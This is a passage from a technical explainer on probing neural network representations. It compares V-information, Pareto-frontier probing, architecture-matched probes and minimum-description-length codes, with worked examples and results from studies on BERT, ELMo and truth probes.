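measured cross-entropy = H(Y|R) + ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃.

Here ε₁ is the V-entropy gap caused by the limits of V, ε₂ comes from imperfect training, and ε₃ comes from the finite test set. A larger family reduces ε₁ but usually increases ε₂, as happened with the unrestricted quadratic reader. If V were as large as BERT, ε₂ would probably dominate, and the result would mostly reflect how well the probe was trained.

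### Probes as simple as possible

The easy-extraction principle is that a probe should be as simple as possible without losing accuracy. If a very simple probe succeeds, the representation must already make the information easy to extract. Hewitt and Liang's selectivity is one way to apply this principle. In their experiments, shrinking an MLP probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity on parts of speech from 4.5 to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was the most popular way to constrain probes, but it did not reliably make them more selective.

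Simplicity is no better than accuracy as the only goal. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) compared BERT with one-hot representations, which identify each word but contain nothing about its context. They measured a linear probe's complexity by its nuclear norm, which reflects the overall size of its weight matrix. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, one-hot and fastText vectors gave better part-of-speech accuracy than BERT at every level of complexity. A word's identity is usually enough to predict its part of speech, since a lookup table labels 86 per cent of English words correctly. Part of the one-hot advantage may also come from the set-up, because training could adjust the one-hot vectors but not BERT's.

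*Pareto Probing* proposes reporting the whole trade-off between accuracy and complexity instead of picking one probe. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. These probes form a curve, the Pareto frontier, and the area under it summarises the representation in one number. The paper also recommends showing the curve, because different curves can have the same area.

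This still requires a measure of complexity. Besides the nuclear norm, the paper uses the rank of the weight matrix, which limits how many independent directions the probe can read. For MLPs, it shuffles the labels and checks how many of them the probe can memorise. By Lee and Kondor's standard, rank is the better measure for linear probes, because an invertible change of coordinates can change the nuclear norm but not the rank. For example, multiplying a hidden state by ten lets a probe make the same predictions with weights one-tenth the size, which reduces the nuclear norm without changing the rank.

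With the memorisation measure, small probes labelled parts of speech about as accurately as large ones, so the frontier was not very informative. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues concluded that the task was too easy and turned to dependency parsing, in which the probe must predict the grammatical links between words across a whole sentence. In English, the area under the frontier was 0.57 for BERT, 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for one-hot vectors. BERT also led in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but fastText was slightly ahead in Marathi, 0.27 to 0.25.

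A frontier prevents a researcher from choosing whichever probe gives the most convenient answer, but it doesn't identify which point on the curve matters for a particular claim. If the claim is about what the model can do with its own hidden states, the researcher can use the model's design to choose that point.

### Probes shaped like part of the model

*The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* proposes that a probe should have the same form as the component that reads the hidden states. V is then the set of functions this component could compute with different weights. The linearity principle is a special case, because an ordinary model's last component is a linear map followed by a softmax.

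The paper tests the idea on attention heads, the components that let a transformer combine information from different words. A head gives each pair of words i and j a score and turns the scores into weights:

αᵢⱼ = (K rᵢ)ᵀ(Q rⱼ)

wᵢⱼ = exp(αᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(αᵢₖ)

Here rᵢ and rⱼ are the hidden states of the two words, and K and Q are matrices that the model learns in training. The weights determine how much information the head takes from each word.

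The target was the sentence's dependency tree, in which every word except the root links to the word it depends on. In "greed can blind love", for example, "love" links to "blind". The probe had the form of an attention head of the usual size, but started with random K and Q. It scored a tree by multiplying the weights of all its links, then divided by the total score of all possible trees:

q(tree) = Π wᵢⱼ over the tree's links / the sum of the same product over all trees.

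A 15-word sentence, the average length in the English data, has about 29 quadrillion possible trees. The matrix–tree theorem makes it possible to calculate the total without listing them. The researchers trained K and Q to give the correct trees high probability and left the language model unchanged. To estimate the uncertainty without data, they trained the same kind of probe on word positions alone.

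A larger neural network estimated the mutual information at 31.2 bits per English sentence. The table gives the most information that the attention-head probe extracted from any layer of BERT and two of its variants.

| Model | Best layer | Bits per sentence | Share of 31.2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 7 | 28.0 | 90% |
| RoBERTa | 9 | 25.5 | 82% |
| ALBERT | 7 | 27.7 | 89% |

The probe could not do this with an untrained transformer of the same design, so the result depends on what the models learned. The pattern also held for BERT in Basque, Tamil and Turkish. Forcing K and Q to be equal, as in some earlier probes, lowered the best English result to 23 bits. This makes the score from word i to word j equal the score from j to i, a restriction that real attention heads don't have. Those earlier probes therefore underestimated what a head could extract.

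These results date from 2022, and all three models are much older and smaller than current chatbots. The three models also process text in both directions, so a word's hidden state can reflect the words after it. The numbers may not hold for models that process text only from left to right.

### What a component could extract and what it does extract

The researchers also tested BERT's own attention heads. They kept the pretrained K and Q, put the resulting weights into the tree formula and counted how many words each head linked correctly. No head's weights closely resembled syntax trees. An attention head could extract most of the tree from BERT's hidden states, but no single head in BERT appears to do so.

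The definition of V-information explains how both findings can be true. It uses the best member of V, whereas the model contains one particular member, f₀, with weights that training has already fixed. The average surprise of f₀ can't be lower than that of the best member, so

H_V(Y) − E[−log₂ f₀[r](y)] ≤ I_V(R → Y).

The left side is what the component extracts, and the right side is what it could extract with the best possible weights. The left side can be zero or negative even when the right side is large. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* leaves open how far apart they usually are. BERT might still use syntax by having several heads each handle a few kinds of link, and testing one head at a time would miss this.

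*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) provides a newer example. Linear probes detected whether a constraint was active in a prompt with 94.5 per cent accuracy in Qwen3-14B and 88.0 per cent in GPT-OSS-20B. If the models relied on that signal, a stronger signal should favour the correct answer over a tempting wrong one. But at the best layers for probing, the correlation between the signal and the gap in the two answers' scores was only 0.125 for Qwen3-14B and 0.224 for GPT-OSS-20B. The highest correlations at any layer were 0.242 and 0.302, compared with a threshold of 0.30 that the researchers had set in advance. The models therefore probably do not rely heavily on the probe's direction, although they may use the constraint through another direction.

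Intervening on a model gives more direct evidence of whether it uses a property. *Refit the Probe* (2026) deletes the directions that a probe uses and measures the change in the model's performance. A new probe can often recover the property after one direction is deleted, so the paper keeps deleting directions until no linear probe beats chance, where possible. It then compares the damage with that from deleting the same number of random directions. In every pretrained model tested, probe accuracy peaked several blocks after the point where deleting a single direction did the most harm. The layer with the most V-information may therefore not be the one where the model depends on the property most.

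### Matching the family to the claim

If the claim is that the model itself could use the information, V should match the component that reads the hidden state next. A linear probe suits the last layer of an ordinary language model, while attention heads or MLP blocks the same size as the model's own suit the middle layers. A weaker probe can miss information the model could use, as the linear probe did in the division experiment, and a stronger one can find information the model can't use. *Steerable but Not Decodable* found that, near the models' output, information about the letters in words lay along directions that the output matrix couldn't read. An MLP probe might recover such information, but the model would have no later layer that could do the same.

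A probe that matches one component supports a claim only about that component. Several later layers together might extract much more. In principle, V could include everything those layers could compute, but a probe of that size would be hard to train well.

For the claim that "an outsider could read this", V should contain every predictor that the outsider could realistically train and run, regardless of the model's design. One probe that succeeds on new examples is enough to support the claim. If a probe fails, another predictor in V may still succeed, and Xu and colleagues' tests of methods for hiding personal attributes show the danger of trying only one family of predictors. An outsider may also succeed by using its own knowledge, as the ideal observer did with the statement about Australia's capital, so its success doesn't show that the model worked out the answer.

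## Description-length probing: charging for what the probe has to learn

Instead of restricting the predictors, as V-information does, description length charges a probe for whatever it learns from the labels.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) introduced this way of scoring probes. It is based on a principle Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978, that the best explanation of a set of data is the one that gives the shortest description of it (Grünwald and Roos, 2019, *Minimum Description Length Revisited*).

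### The transmission game

Alice has the hidden states for 1,000 statements and a label marking each statement as true or false. Bob has the same hidden states in the same order, but no labels. Alice must send him all the labels without error, in as few bits as possible.

She can always ignore the hidden states and send the labels with the uniform code, which uses log₂ K bits per label when there are K possible labels. Sending n labels then takes n log₂ K bits, so 1,000 true/false labels take 1,000 bits.

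If Alice and Bob already share a trained probe p, she can give short codes to the labels that the probe considers likely. A standard result in coding theory says that the total can be as low as

L = Σ −log₂ p(yᵢ|xᵢ),

to within one bit for the whole message. This is the probe's cross-entropy multiplied by the number of labels, so a probe with a cross-entropy of 0.2 bits would reduce the message from 1,000 bits to 200. Researchers don't compress any actual files. They calculate the length from the probe's probabilities.

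But Bob doesn't have the probe, and he can't train it without the labels. If Alice could send it without counting its bits, she could use one that had memorised all 1,000 labels, and the rest of the message would take almost no bits. The codelength must therefore also include the information Bob needs to make the probe's predictions.

Under this rule, a probe cannot shorten the code by memorising noise. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) proves that if the labels are independent coin flips, the chance of saving more than 11 bits is at most 1 in 1,024, whatever code Alice uses and however many labels there are.

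On average, a code still can't save more bits per label than the mutual information between the label and the hidden states. That limit doesn't distinguish a trained network from an untrained one, but the amount Bob must learn before he can use the information does. Unlike the ideal observer, he starts with no knowledge of geography. If the hidden states only identified the text, he would have to learn each fact from its label, and the label of each new fact would still take about 1 bit to send. If the model had separated true statements from false ones along a single direction, Bob could learn that direction from a few labels, and the remaining labels would take few bits to send.

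### Sending the probe's weights

The most direct method is a two-part code, in which Alice sends the probe's weights θ and then the labels:

L = L_weights(θ) + Σ −log₂ p_θ(yᵢ|xᵢ).

Computers usually store a weight in 32 bits, which is far too many for this purpose. At that precision, a linear probe on a hidden state with 4,096 coordinates would need about 131,000 bits for its weights but save at most 1,000 bits on the labels.

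Most weights don't need so much precision. In the variational code, Alice chooses a probability distribution β over the weights instead of one exact setting. She makes β narrow for weights whose values matter and wide for the others. She and Bob agree in advance on a prior distribution α, without looking at the labels.

A trick called the bits-back argument gives the cost. Alice draws a setting θ at random from β and sends it to Bob, rounded to steps of size ε. For a single weight, the prior gives this value a probability of about α(θ)ε, so sending it takes −log₂(α(θ)ε) bits. But Alice doesn't need to waste random bits on the draw. She can use the bits of some other message that she wants Bob to have anyway. Once Bob has the weights and the labels, he can repeat Alice's training, work out β and recover the other message from the value she drew. He gets back −log₂(β(θ)ε) bits. The net cost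 is log₂(β(θ)/α(θ)), in which ε has cancelled, and its average over β is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between β and α. The whole codelength is therefore

L_var = KL(β ‖ α) + E[Σ −log₂ p_θ(yᵢ|xᵢ)],

where E averages over settings drawn from β. The first term pays for the probe and the second for the labels.

Suppose the prior for one weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the probe needs a value near 1. If β has a standard deviation of 0.1, the weight adds 3.3 bits to the description length. Reducing that standard deviation to 0.01 raises the figure to 6.6 bits. A weight the probe doesn't need adds no bits, because Alice can leave β equal to α.

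Researchers can train a probe to minimise L_var directly. Voita and Titov used a prior that favours removing whole units from the probe during training, so they could also see how large a network each task required.

### Letting Bob train the probe himself

The online code, also called the prequential code, sends no weights. Grünwald and Roos trace it to work by Rissanen and by Philip Dawid in 1984. Blier and Ollivier applied it to deep networks that classify images, and Voita and Titov then applied it to probes.

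Alice and Bob first agree on the probe's design, its starting weights, the training procedure and any random numbers it uses. They also divide the data into blocks. Alice sends the first block of labels with the uniform code. Both of them then train a probe on that block, and because they follow the same procedure, they get identical probes. Alice uses this probe to encode the second block. They train a new probe on both blocks, use it for the third, and continue until Bob has every label. If the blocks end at t₁, t₂, …, t_S = n, the codelength is

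L_online = t₁ log₂ K + Σ −log₂ p_s(labels t_s + 1 to t_{s+1}), summed over s = 1 to S − 1,

where p_s is the probe trained on the first t_s labels.

Suppose A and B are two representations of the same 1,000 statements, half of them true. The blocks end at statements 100, 200, 400 and 1,000.

| Labels sent | Labels used for training | A, bits per label | A, total | B, bits per label | B, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
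| 1–100 | 0 | 1.0 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.9 | 90 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.3 | 60 | 0.7 | 140 |
| 401–1,000 | 400 | 0.2 | 120 | 0.2 | 120 |
| All | | | **330** | | **450** |

A probe trained on 400 labels does equally well on both representations. An experimenter who measured only its cross-entropy would estimate 0.8 bits of V-information for each. The codelengths differ by 120 bits because the probe needs more labels to learn how to decode B.

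Researchers often report a compression ratio, the uniform codelength divided by the actual one. It is 3.0 for A and 2.2 for B, and higher is better. Blier and Ollivier use the inverse, which gives 0.33 and 0.45, so readers have to check which convention a paper follows.

### How much of the online code pays for the probe

Alice uses every bit of the online code to send labels, but Bob ends up with a trained probe as well as the labels. Blier and Ollivier suggest measuring the probe's share of the code length by subtracting the number of bits Alice would need to send the same labels if Bob already had the final probe. Voita and Titov adopt this as the probe's "model cost". If the final probe in the example has a loss of 0.2 bits per label across all 1,000 statements, the labels account for 200 bits, and the model cost is 130 bits for A and 250 for B.

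For several years this subtraction had only an intuitive justification. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, proved a version of it. Let Q_θ(y) be the probability that the fully trained network gives to all its training labels together, and Q_online(y) the probability that the online code gave them. The model cost is

R = log₂ Q_θ(y) − log₂ Q_online(y).

Now hold the inputs fixed and imagine that the labels could have come out differently. Let P(y) be the true probability of the actual labels, T(θ) the probability that training ends at the weights θ, and T(y|θ) the probability that the labels were y, given that training ended at θ. If training involves no randomness, Bayes' rule gives T(y|θ) = P(y)/T(θ). The proof assumes that Q_θ(y) is at least T(y|θ). Substituting gives

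R ≥ −log₂ T(θ) + log₂(P(y)/Q_online(y)).

The last term averages to a Kullback–Leibler divergence, so its average can't be negative. The average model cost is therefore at least the average of −log₂ T(θ), the number of bits needed to identify the trained weights to someone who knows how likely each outcome of training was. The subtraction gives an upper bound on the information in the weights, and the true amount may be much smaller.

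Yang and colleagues explain that the assumption can fail when a network fits its training labels poorly or when its weights almost completely determine those labels. They could not check the assumption directly, so they instead tested whether R predicts how much worse a network does on new images than on its training images. Across 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the correlation between R and the gap in error rates was 0.92. On a similar collection, 3 of 99 networks had a negative R. All three had learned so little that they labelled fewer than a quarter of their training images correctly. The study did not test language models or probes.

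The split between labels and probe can mislead for probes on hidden states. If a linear probe has enough coordinates to fit its training labels perfectly, the subtraction attributes all 330 bits for A and all 450 for B to the probe, even though some of those bits come from labels that are still hard to predict. The 120-bit difference between the representations would not change, so it is safer to report.

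### When the two codes disagree

In classical statistics, the choice between these codes matters little. For a model with d adjustable parameters that satisfies some strong conditions, the two-part and online codes both have a length of about

nH(Y|X) + (d/2) log₂ n.

With 1,000 labels, the formula would add about 50 bits for a probe with ten parameters and about 20,000 bits for the linear probe with 4,097 weights. The linear probe's 20,000 bits are about twenty times what Alice needs without a probe. Neural networks and large probes don't meet the formula's conditions, so the codes may give different lengths.

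Blier and Ollivier found that different codes gave very different codelengths. Sending the labels of 60,000 handwritten digits took 199 kilobits with the uniform code, 22.2 with the best variational code and 4.1 with the best online code. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 166, 89.0 and 45.3. Blier and Ollivier had expected the variational code to do well, because its training minimises the codelength directly, and they left why it did worse than the online code as an open problem. The simple distributions they used for β may have been unable to capture how the weights depend on one another.

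Despite the word "minimum" in the method's name, each code gives only an upper bound on the length of the shortest possible description. A short code proves that a short description exists, but a long one may only mean that the encoding method was poor.

### Real and random tags in ELMo

Voita and Titov tested both codes on Hewitt and Liang's control task, which assigns a random tag to each distinct word. They used ELMo, as in the original experiments, and a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Encoding the labels for about 950,000 words would take more than 5,000 kilobits with the uniform code. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for real tags and the second is for random ones.

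| ELMo layer | Accuracy | Variational code, kilobits | Online code, kilobits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% / 96.3% | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

Layer 0 gives each word the same vector wherever it appears. The random tags depend only on the word, so a probe can predict them almost perfectly once it has memorised them. Real tags also depend on context. "Run", for example, can be a noun or a verb, but its layer 0 vector is the same in both cases. Accuracy is therefore higher for the random tags, but their online code is 75 per cent longer because the probe must learn each word's random tag separately. Similar words tend to share a real part of speech, so the probe can often guess the real tag of a word it hasn't seen.

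The probes' final sizes fit this explanation. After the variational method had removed the units that added more to the description length than they saved, the layer 0 probe for real tags had 33 units in one hidden layer and 49 in the other. The probe for random tags had 214 and 137.

Unlike the coin flips in the earlier theorem, the random tags still take far fewer bits to send than the uniform code requires. A common word occurs thousands of times with the same tag, and Alice has to teach Bob that tag only once.

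Voita and Titov repeated the test with ten probes, which had one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. At layer 0, accuracy was higher for the random tags than for the real ones with eight of the ten probes. The two exceptions had hidden layers of 50 units. Both codes were shorter for the real tags with all ten probes. Voita and Titov conclude that accuracy is "wrong" in those eight cases, which is true if the goal is to find out whether a representation is organised around a property. But accuracy correctly measured how well a trained probe can predict the tags, because layer 0 determines the random tags more completely than the real ones.

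Codelength also gave a more stable comparison of layers across random seeds than accuracy did. With one seed, accuracy was 97.48 per cent at layer 1 and 97.31 at layer 2, but with another it was 97.38 and 97.48. Codelength was consistently and clearly shorter at layer 1.

Layer 2 still does better than layer 1 on Hewitt and Liang's selectivity measure. The online codelengths show the same pattern, with a gap between real and random tags of 419 kilobits at layer 1 and 602 at layer 2. Real parts of speech are easiest to learn from layer 1, but individual words are harder to memorise from layer 2. A researcher still has to decide which of these facts matters for the claim.

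### Trained and random networks

Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a copy whose layers above the word vectors had random weights. They probed both for seven properties, from parts of speech to whether two expressions refer to the same thing. The table shows the online codes for the first layer, next to those for the word vectors alone.

| Property | Accuracy, random / trained | Word vectors, kilobits | Random layer, kilobits | Trained layer, kilobits |
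|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 95.7% / 97.8% | 462 | 294 | 192 |
| Type of phrase | 77.6% / 86.4% | 1,149 | 1,081 | 570 |
| Type of grammatical link | 90.3% / 94.0% | 175 | 106 | 74 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% / 95.0% | 40 | 35 | 27 |
| Role in an event | 84.4% / 91.9% | 381 | 365 | 212 |
| Same referent | 90.7% / 92.9% | 60 | 65 | 51 |
| Relation between two nouns | 69.1% / 75.2% | 15.9 | 11.8 | 8.8 |

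The trained network gives shorter codes for all seven properties. For parts of speech, accuracy differs by 2 points, while the random layer's code is 53 per cent longer.

The variational codes include an exception. At ELMo's second layer, sending the labels for whether two expressions have the same referent took 56.8 kilobits with the trained network and 54.3 with the random one, although accuracy was almost 2 points higher with the trained network.

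The size of the trained layers' advantage also depends on the measure. Voita and Titov report that random layers gain less than half as much from context as trained ones, which is true of compression ratios. But relative to the word vectors, the random layer saved 62 per cent as many bits as the trained layer on parts of speech and 68 per cent as many on grammatical links, compared with only 12 per cent on types of phrase and 9 per cent on roles in an event. Randomly mixing in neighbouring words apparently provides much of the saving on the first two properties, while the others depend much more on what ELMo learned in training.

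A short code is therefore not enough to show that a model has learned a property. The random layer compressed the part-of-speech labels by a factor of 38.5, which could be mistaken for evidence of learning without a trained layer for comparison.

### What the codelength still depends on

Voita and Titov argue that description length removes the need to search for the right probe settings. Their results support this for the ranking of real against random tags, but the lengths themselves can vary considerably with the settings. Across the ten probes, the online code at layer 0 ranged only from 163 to 173 kilobits for real tags, but from 275 to 438 for random ones. The smallest probes produced the longest codes for random tags because they lacked the capacity to memorise them. The difference in code length between the two tasks therefore depends heavily on the probe, so the family of allowed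 predictors still matters, as it does for V-information.

The variational code also depends on the prior, because different priors assign different code lengths to the same probe. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and colleagues show that penalising the size of a linear probe's weights amounts to choosing a prior that favours small weights. They added complexity measures based on memorisation partly so that researchers would not have to choose a prior.

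The online code needs no prior, but its length depends on how well the probe learns. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) notes that the code has no explicit penalty for complexity, because Alice never sends the model. A huge probe therefore doesn't lengthen the code if it learns quickly. The code length also excludes anything Alice and Bob agree on in advance, including the probe's starting weights. If the probe were a language model trained on an encyclopedia, it would already contain many facts about geography. The code for true and false statements could then be very short because of the probe's earlier training rather than the hidden states. A simple probe with random starting weights avoids this problem.

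The choice of block sizes also affects the comparison. Suppose Alice had sent the first 400 labels in the A/B example with the uniform code, and the remaining 600 with a probe trained on those 400. Both representations would then have taken 400 + 120 = 520 bits, and A would have lost its advantage. Voita and Titov ended their first block at 0.1 per cent of the data and roughly doubled the total each time so that they could detect early differences in learning, though half of all the labels still fall in the last block.

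Small early blocks carry a different risk. A large probe can overfit its first few labels and make confident mistakes, which take more bits to encode than they would under the uniform code. After seeing 1,000 CIFAR-10 labels, one of Blier and Ollivier's networks encoded new labels in fewer bits than the uniform code, but it needed 5,000 before its total fell below the uniform total. They reduced the excess by switching between models, or between copies of the same model that had stopped training at different points. Without such a correction, a long code may reflect poor early training rather than a poorly organised representation.

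The number of labels also changes the result, because the bits needed for learning make up a smaller share of a longer message. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) shows that the variational code is subject to the same kind of sample-size bounds as accuracy, so including the probe in the description length doesn't remove the need for enough data.

### Recent uses

Most recent studies choose the online code, which works with an ordinary probe and training procedure. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) reports compression ratios for features of speech sounds to compare languages with data sets of different sizes. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) applies the code to a model that forecasts time series. To save computation, the study keeps updating one probe with a mixture of new and old examples instead of training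 a new probe for every block. This is a different learning algorithm, so its codelengths are not directly comparable with those from full retraining.

Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, use codelength to test explanations. They gave five language models passages that contradicted what the models had learned in training, such as one placing the headquarters of the Welsh football club Newport County in Ankara. A model might answer from the passage or from memory. Four methods scored how much each word had influenced the answer, and a probe tried to predict the source of the answer from the five highest scores. A shorter online code meant a more informative explanation. They also estimated mutual information, which they considered prone to overfitting. Both measures showed similar trends. Two widely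 used methods, based on gradients and on attention, left about 91 per cent of the uncertainty about the source in place. The probe received only the scores, not the hidden states, so a poor result is weak evidence about what the models had computed.

*Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) makes a related argument from the probe's limited capacity. N random binary labels contain N bits, so a probe whose weights can store at most P bits can't have memorised them if P is much smaller than N. The paper infers that a probe with high accuracy must be drawing on knowledge in the language model. But real labels are not random, and a small probe may learn a simple rule that connects them to the wording of the text. Zhang and Bowman's experiments showed that such a rule can work even on an untrained network, so ruling out memorisation doesn't show that the accuracy comes from the model's knowledge.

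*Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (Zakizadeh and Pilehvar, 2025) comes closest to comparing what a model contains with what it outputs. It measures how well the hidden states of BERT and similar models compress the gender of people described in short biographies, and whether methods for reducing gender bias change this. The paper's formula divides the online codelength by the uniform one, but the reported values only make sense if the division is reversed, so that shorter codes get higher numbers.

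In the final layer of BERT-large, the compression ratio was 23.08. Retraining the model from scratch on text with gendered terms replaced reduced it to 11.98, while applying the same method to the already trained model reduced it only to 20.34. With two gender labels, the uniform code uses 1 bit per person, so even the drop to 11.98 raised the description length only from 0.04 to 0.08 bits per person. Gender remained very easy to learn from the hidden states after either treatment.

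In the smaller BERT-base, extra dropout after the original training improved the scores on all three tests of biased output. But the compression of gender in the final layer rose slightly, from 23.47 to 24.63, so the hidden states still revealed gender as readily as before. The output tests measure a model's preferences between words and sentences, not how many bits its outputs reveal about a person's gender, so these results can't show how much more information about gender the hidden states held than the outputs did.

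## How the verdict changes with the number of labelled examples

Collecting more labelled statements can reverse the ranking of two representations, even if the language model, the probe and the property stay the same. The ranking by V-information and the ranking by codelength may also reverse at different numbers of labelled statements. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) explains such reversals with a single graph.

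### The loss-data curve

The graph plots L(n), a probe's average cross-entropy on new examples, against n, the number of labels in its training set. This loss-data curve usually falls as n grows and then levels off. Each measure is a different reading of it:

- The loss of a probe trained on n labels is the height of the curve at n.
- The online codelength is the area under the curve up to n, because each label is encoded by a probe trained on the labels before it. Sending labels in blocks approximates this area with rectangles.
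- The V-entropy H_V(Y|X) is the level at which the curve flattens, if V stays fixed and training finds its best member as the labels accumulate. V-information is H_V(Y) minus this level.

Whitney and colleagues treat the final level as a measure of mutual information, which is right only if the probe can represent the true probabilities.

Trained and untrained networks were easier to tell apart when Zhang and Bowman trained their probes on only 1 per cent of the labelled examples. Voita and Titov describe such cuts as an indirect way to measure the effort that the online code measures.

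The graph also shows how codelength and V-information are related. Suppose L(n) approaches H_V(Y|X). Then for any small margin, say 0.01 bits, there is some number of labels m after which every further label takes within 0.01 bits of the V-entropy. The first m labels may take many more bits, but their total is fixed, so it adds less and less to the average as n grows. Therefore

L_online(n) / n → H_V(Y|X).

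If two representations have different V-entropies, the difference between their codelengths eventually grows in proportion to the number of labelled examples, so codelength ends up ranking them in the same order as V-information. If the V-entropies are equal, the V-information is equal too, but the codelengths can still differ by the number of bits used for learning.

In the earlier example, encoding 1,000 labels took 330 bits with representation A and 450 with B, and both probes ended with a loss of 0.2 bits per label. If the loss stayed at that level, encoding 100,000 labels would take 20,130 bits with A and 20,250 with B. The difference would still be 120 bits, but the compression ratio would rise from 3.0 to 4.97 for A and from 2.2 to 4.94 for B. Compression ratios from data sets of different sizes are therefore not directly comparable.

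### A noisy copy against the raw input

Whitney and colleagues show how a ranking can reverse with an example based on parity, which extends XOR to more than two bits. Each input x is a string of d random bits. A fixed secret string s selects some of the positions, and the label is 1 if the selected bits contain an odd number of ones:

y = ⟨x, s⟩ mod 2.

One representation is a copy of the label that is wrong with probability α, and the other is the raw string x. In this example, d = 100 and α = 0.1.

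With the noisy copy, encoding each label takes 0.47 bits however many labels there are, plus a few bits in total for learning how reliable the copy is.

With the raw input, the learner can treat each labelled string as an equation about s and solve the equations by Gaussian elimination. If a new string is not a sum (mod 2) of earlier ones, half of the remaining candidates for s predict 0 and half predict 1, so its label takes 1 bit. Otherwise the earlier labels determine the new one, which takes no bits. At most 100 strings can be independent in this sense, so the total never exceeds 100 bits.

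| Labels | Noisy copy, loss | Noisy copy, codelength | Raw input, loss | Raw input, codelength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.47 | 23 | 1.00 | 50 |
| 150 | 0.47 | 70 | 0.00 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.47 | 469 | 0.00 | 100 |

The raw input has a lower loss on new examples than the noisy copy after about 100 labels, but its code becomes shorter only after about 213. Between those points, the two measures give opposite rankings because the raw input's codelength still includes the bits used to find s.

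The result also depends on V. This learner searches through parity functions. If V contained only logistic regressions and s selected two or more positions, the raw input would have no V-information, as in the XOR example. The noisy copy would then score higher than the raw input at every n.

### Crossings in real data

Whitney and colleagues found the same kind of reversal with handwritten digits. They compared the raw pixels with the last hidden layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs and with the eight numbers to which an autoencoder reduces each digit. Losses and codelengths are in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits).

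| Representation | Loss, 60 labels | Codelength, 60 labels | Loss, 31,936 labels | Codelength, 31,936 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph network | 0.88 | 123 | 0.05 | 2,165 |
| Raw pixels | 1.54 | 147 | 0.10 | 5,002 |
| Autoencoder | 0.70 | 94 | 0.13 | 4,898 |

The autoencoder is best by both measures with 60 labels, and the photograph network is best with 31,936. With the larger number, the pixels beat the autoencoder on loss but still have a slightly longer code, as the raw input did in the parity example with 150 labels.

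The ranking of ELMo's layers 0 and 1 also depended on the number of labels. The code for layer 0 was 12 per cent shorter than the code for layer 1 with 461 part-of-speech labels, but 76 per cent longer with about 475,000.

The best evidence on probes that detect true statements comes from Wu and Wei's *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026). They found that many public data sets on AI safety are too easy or too small to show the whole curve of performance against number of labels, because probes either come close to their best performance with 32 labels or are still improving when the labels run out. So they built larger sets of matched examples, such as a true statement that someone served in the United States Army and a false one that replaces "Army" with "Marine Corps". They trained probes on 20 language models, using between 32 and a million labels.

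On Qwen2.5-32B, a linear probe that reads one layer at the last token was better with fewer than about 9,100 labels, and a larger probe that reads every layer at every token was better with more. Researchers with 1,000 labels would therefore recommend a different probe for this model than researchers with 100,000.

The number of labels also affects comparisons between models. Wu and Wei measured error as 1 − AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing. In their fitted curves for the larger probe, the error takes 8,200 labels to fall halfway from guessing to its final level on the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters), but only 240 on the 72-billion-parameter model. With 1,000 labels, the error would have fallen about 11 per cent of the way on the small model and 81 per cent on the large one. A study of that size would exaggerate the difference between what the probe can eventually extract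 from the two models. These curves can't be converted directly into codelengths because the errors are not in bits.

More labels can also change which feature a probe uses. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) assigns each possible predictor a fixed number of bits for learning it, plus a further number for each label. In the parity example, the totals after n labels are about 0.47n bits for the noisy copy and 100 bits for the raw input. As n grows, the predictor with the shortest description therefore changes from a simple one to a more complicated and accurate one.

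Experiments tested whether neural networks switch between clues as the theory predicts, using a task that asked whether a handwritten digit was below or above five. In one version, the digit's colour was an easy but unreliable clue. Networks relied on colour when they had few training images and on the digit's shape when they had more. In another version, a watermark predicted the label better than the shape did, but only for a network that had learned many arbitrary patterns. Networks relied on shape with a moderate number of images and switched to the watermarks with more. Across the versions, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, although the switches were more gradual than predicted.

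These were image networks, not probes, but a truth probe could behave similarly. With few labels it might learn a crude clue in the wording, and with very many it might learn peculiarities of the data set. In that case, the largest label set would not be the best test of whether the hidden states represent truth.

### Choosing a target loss instead of a sample size

Whitney and colleagues propose fixing how good the probe must be and measuring what it takes to get there. The experimenter chooses a target loss ε. The ε sample complexity is the number of labels needed to reach it:

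εSC = the smallest n for which L(n) ≤ ε.

The surplus description length (SDL) is the area between the curve and the target, counting only the part above the target:

SDL = Σ max(0, L(i) − ε), summed over all i.

If the curve never rises again after reaching the target, adding labels changes neither measure's value. The table applies both measures to representations A and B, whose probes were trained on at most 400 labels.

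| Target loss | Labels needed, A / B | SDL in bits, A / B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 / 400 | 50 / 130 |
| 0.2 | 400 / 400 | 130 / 250 |
| 0.1 | More than 400 for both | More than 230 / more than 350 |

If there are too few labelled examples to reach the target, the measures give only lower bounds. This happened for all three digit representations with 60 labels and a target of 0.1 nats, so neither measure prematurely ranked the autoencoder first. With the larger data set, the photograph network needed 3,395 labels to reach the target and the pixels needed all 31,936. The autoencoder still did not reach it, so its values remained lower bounds.

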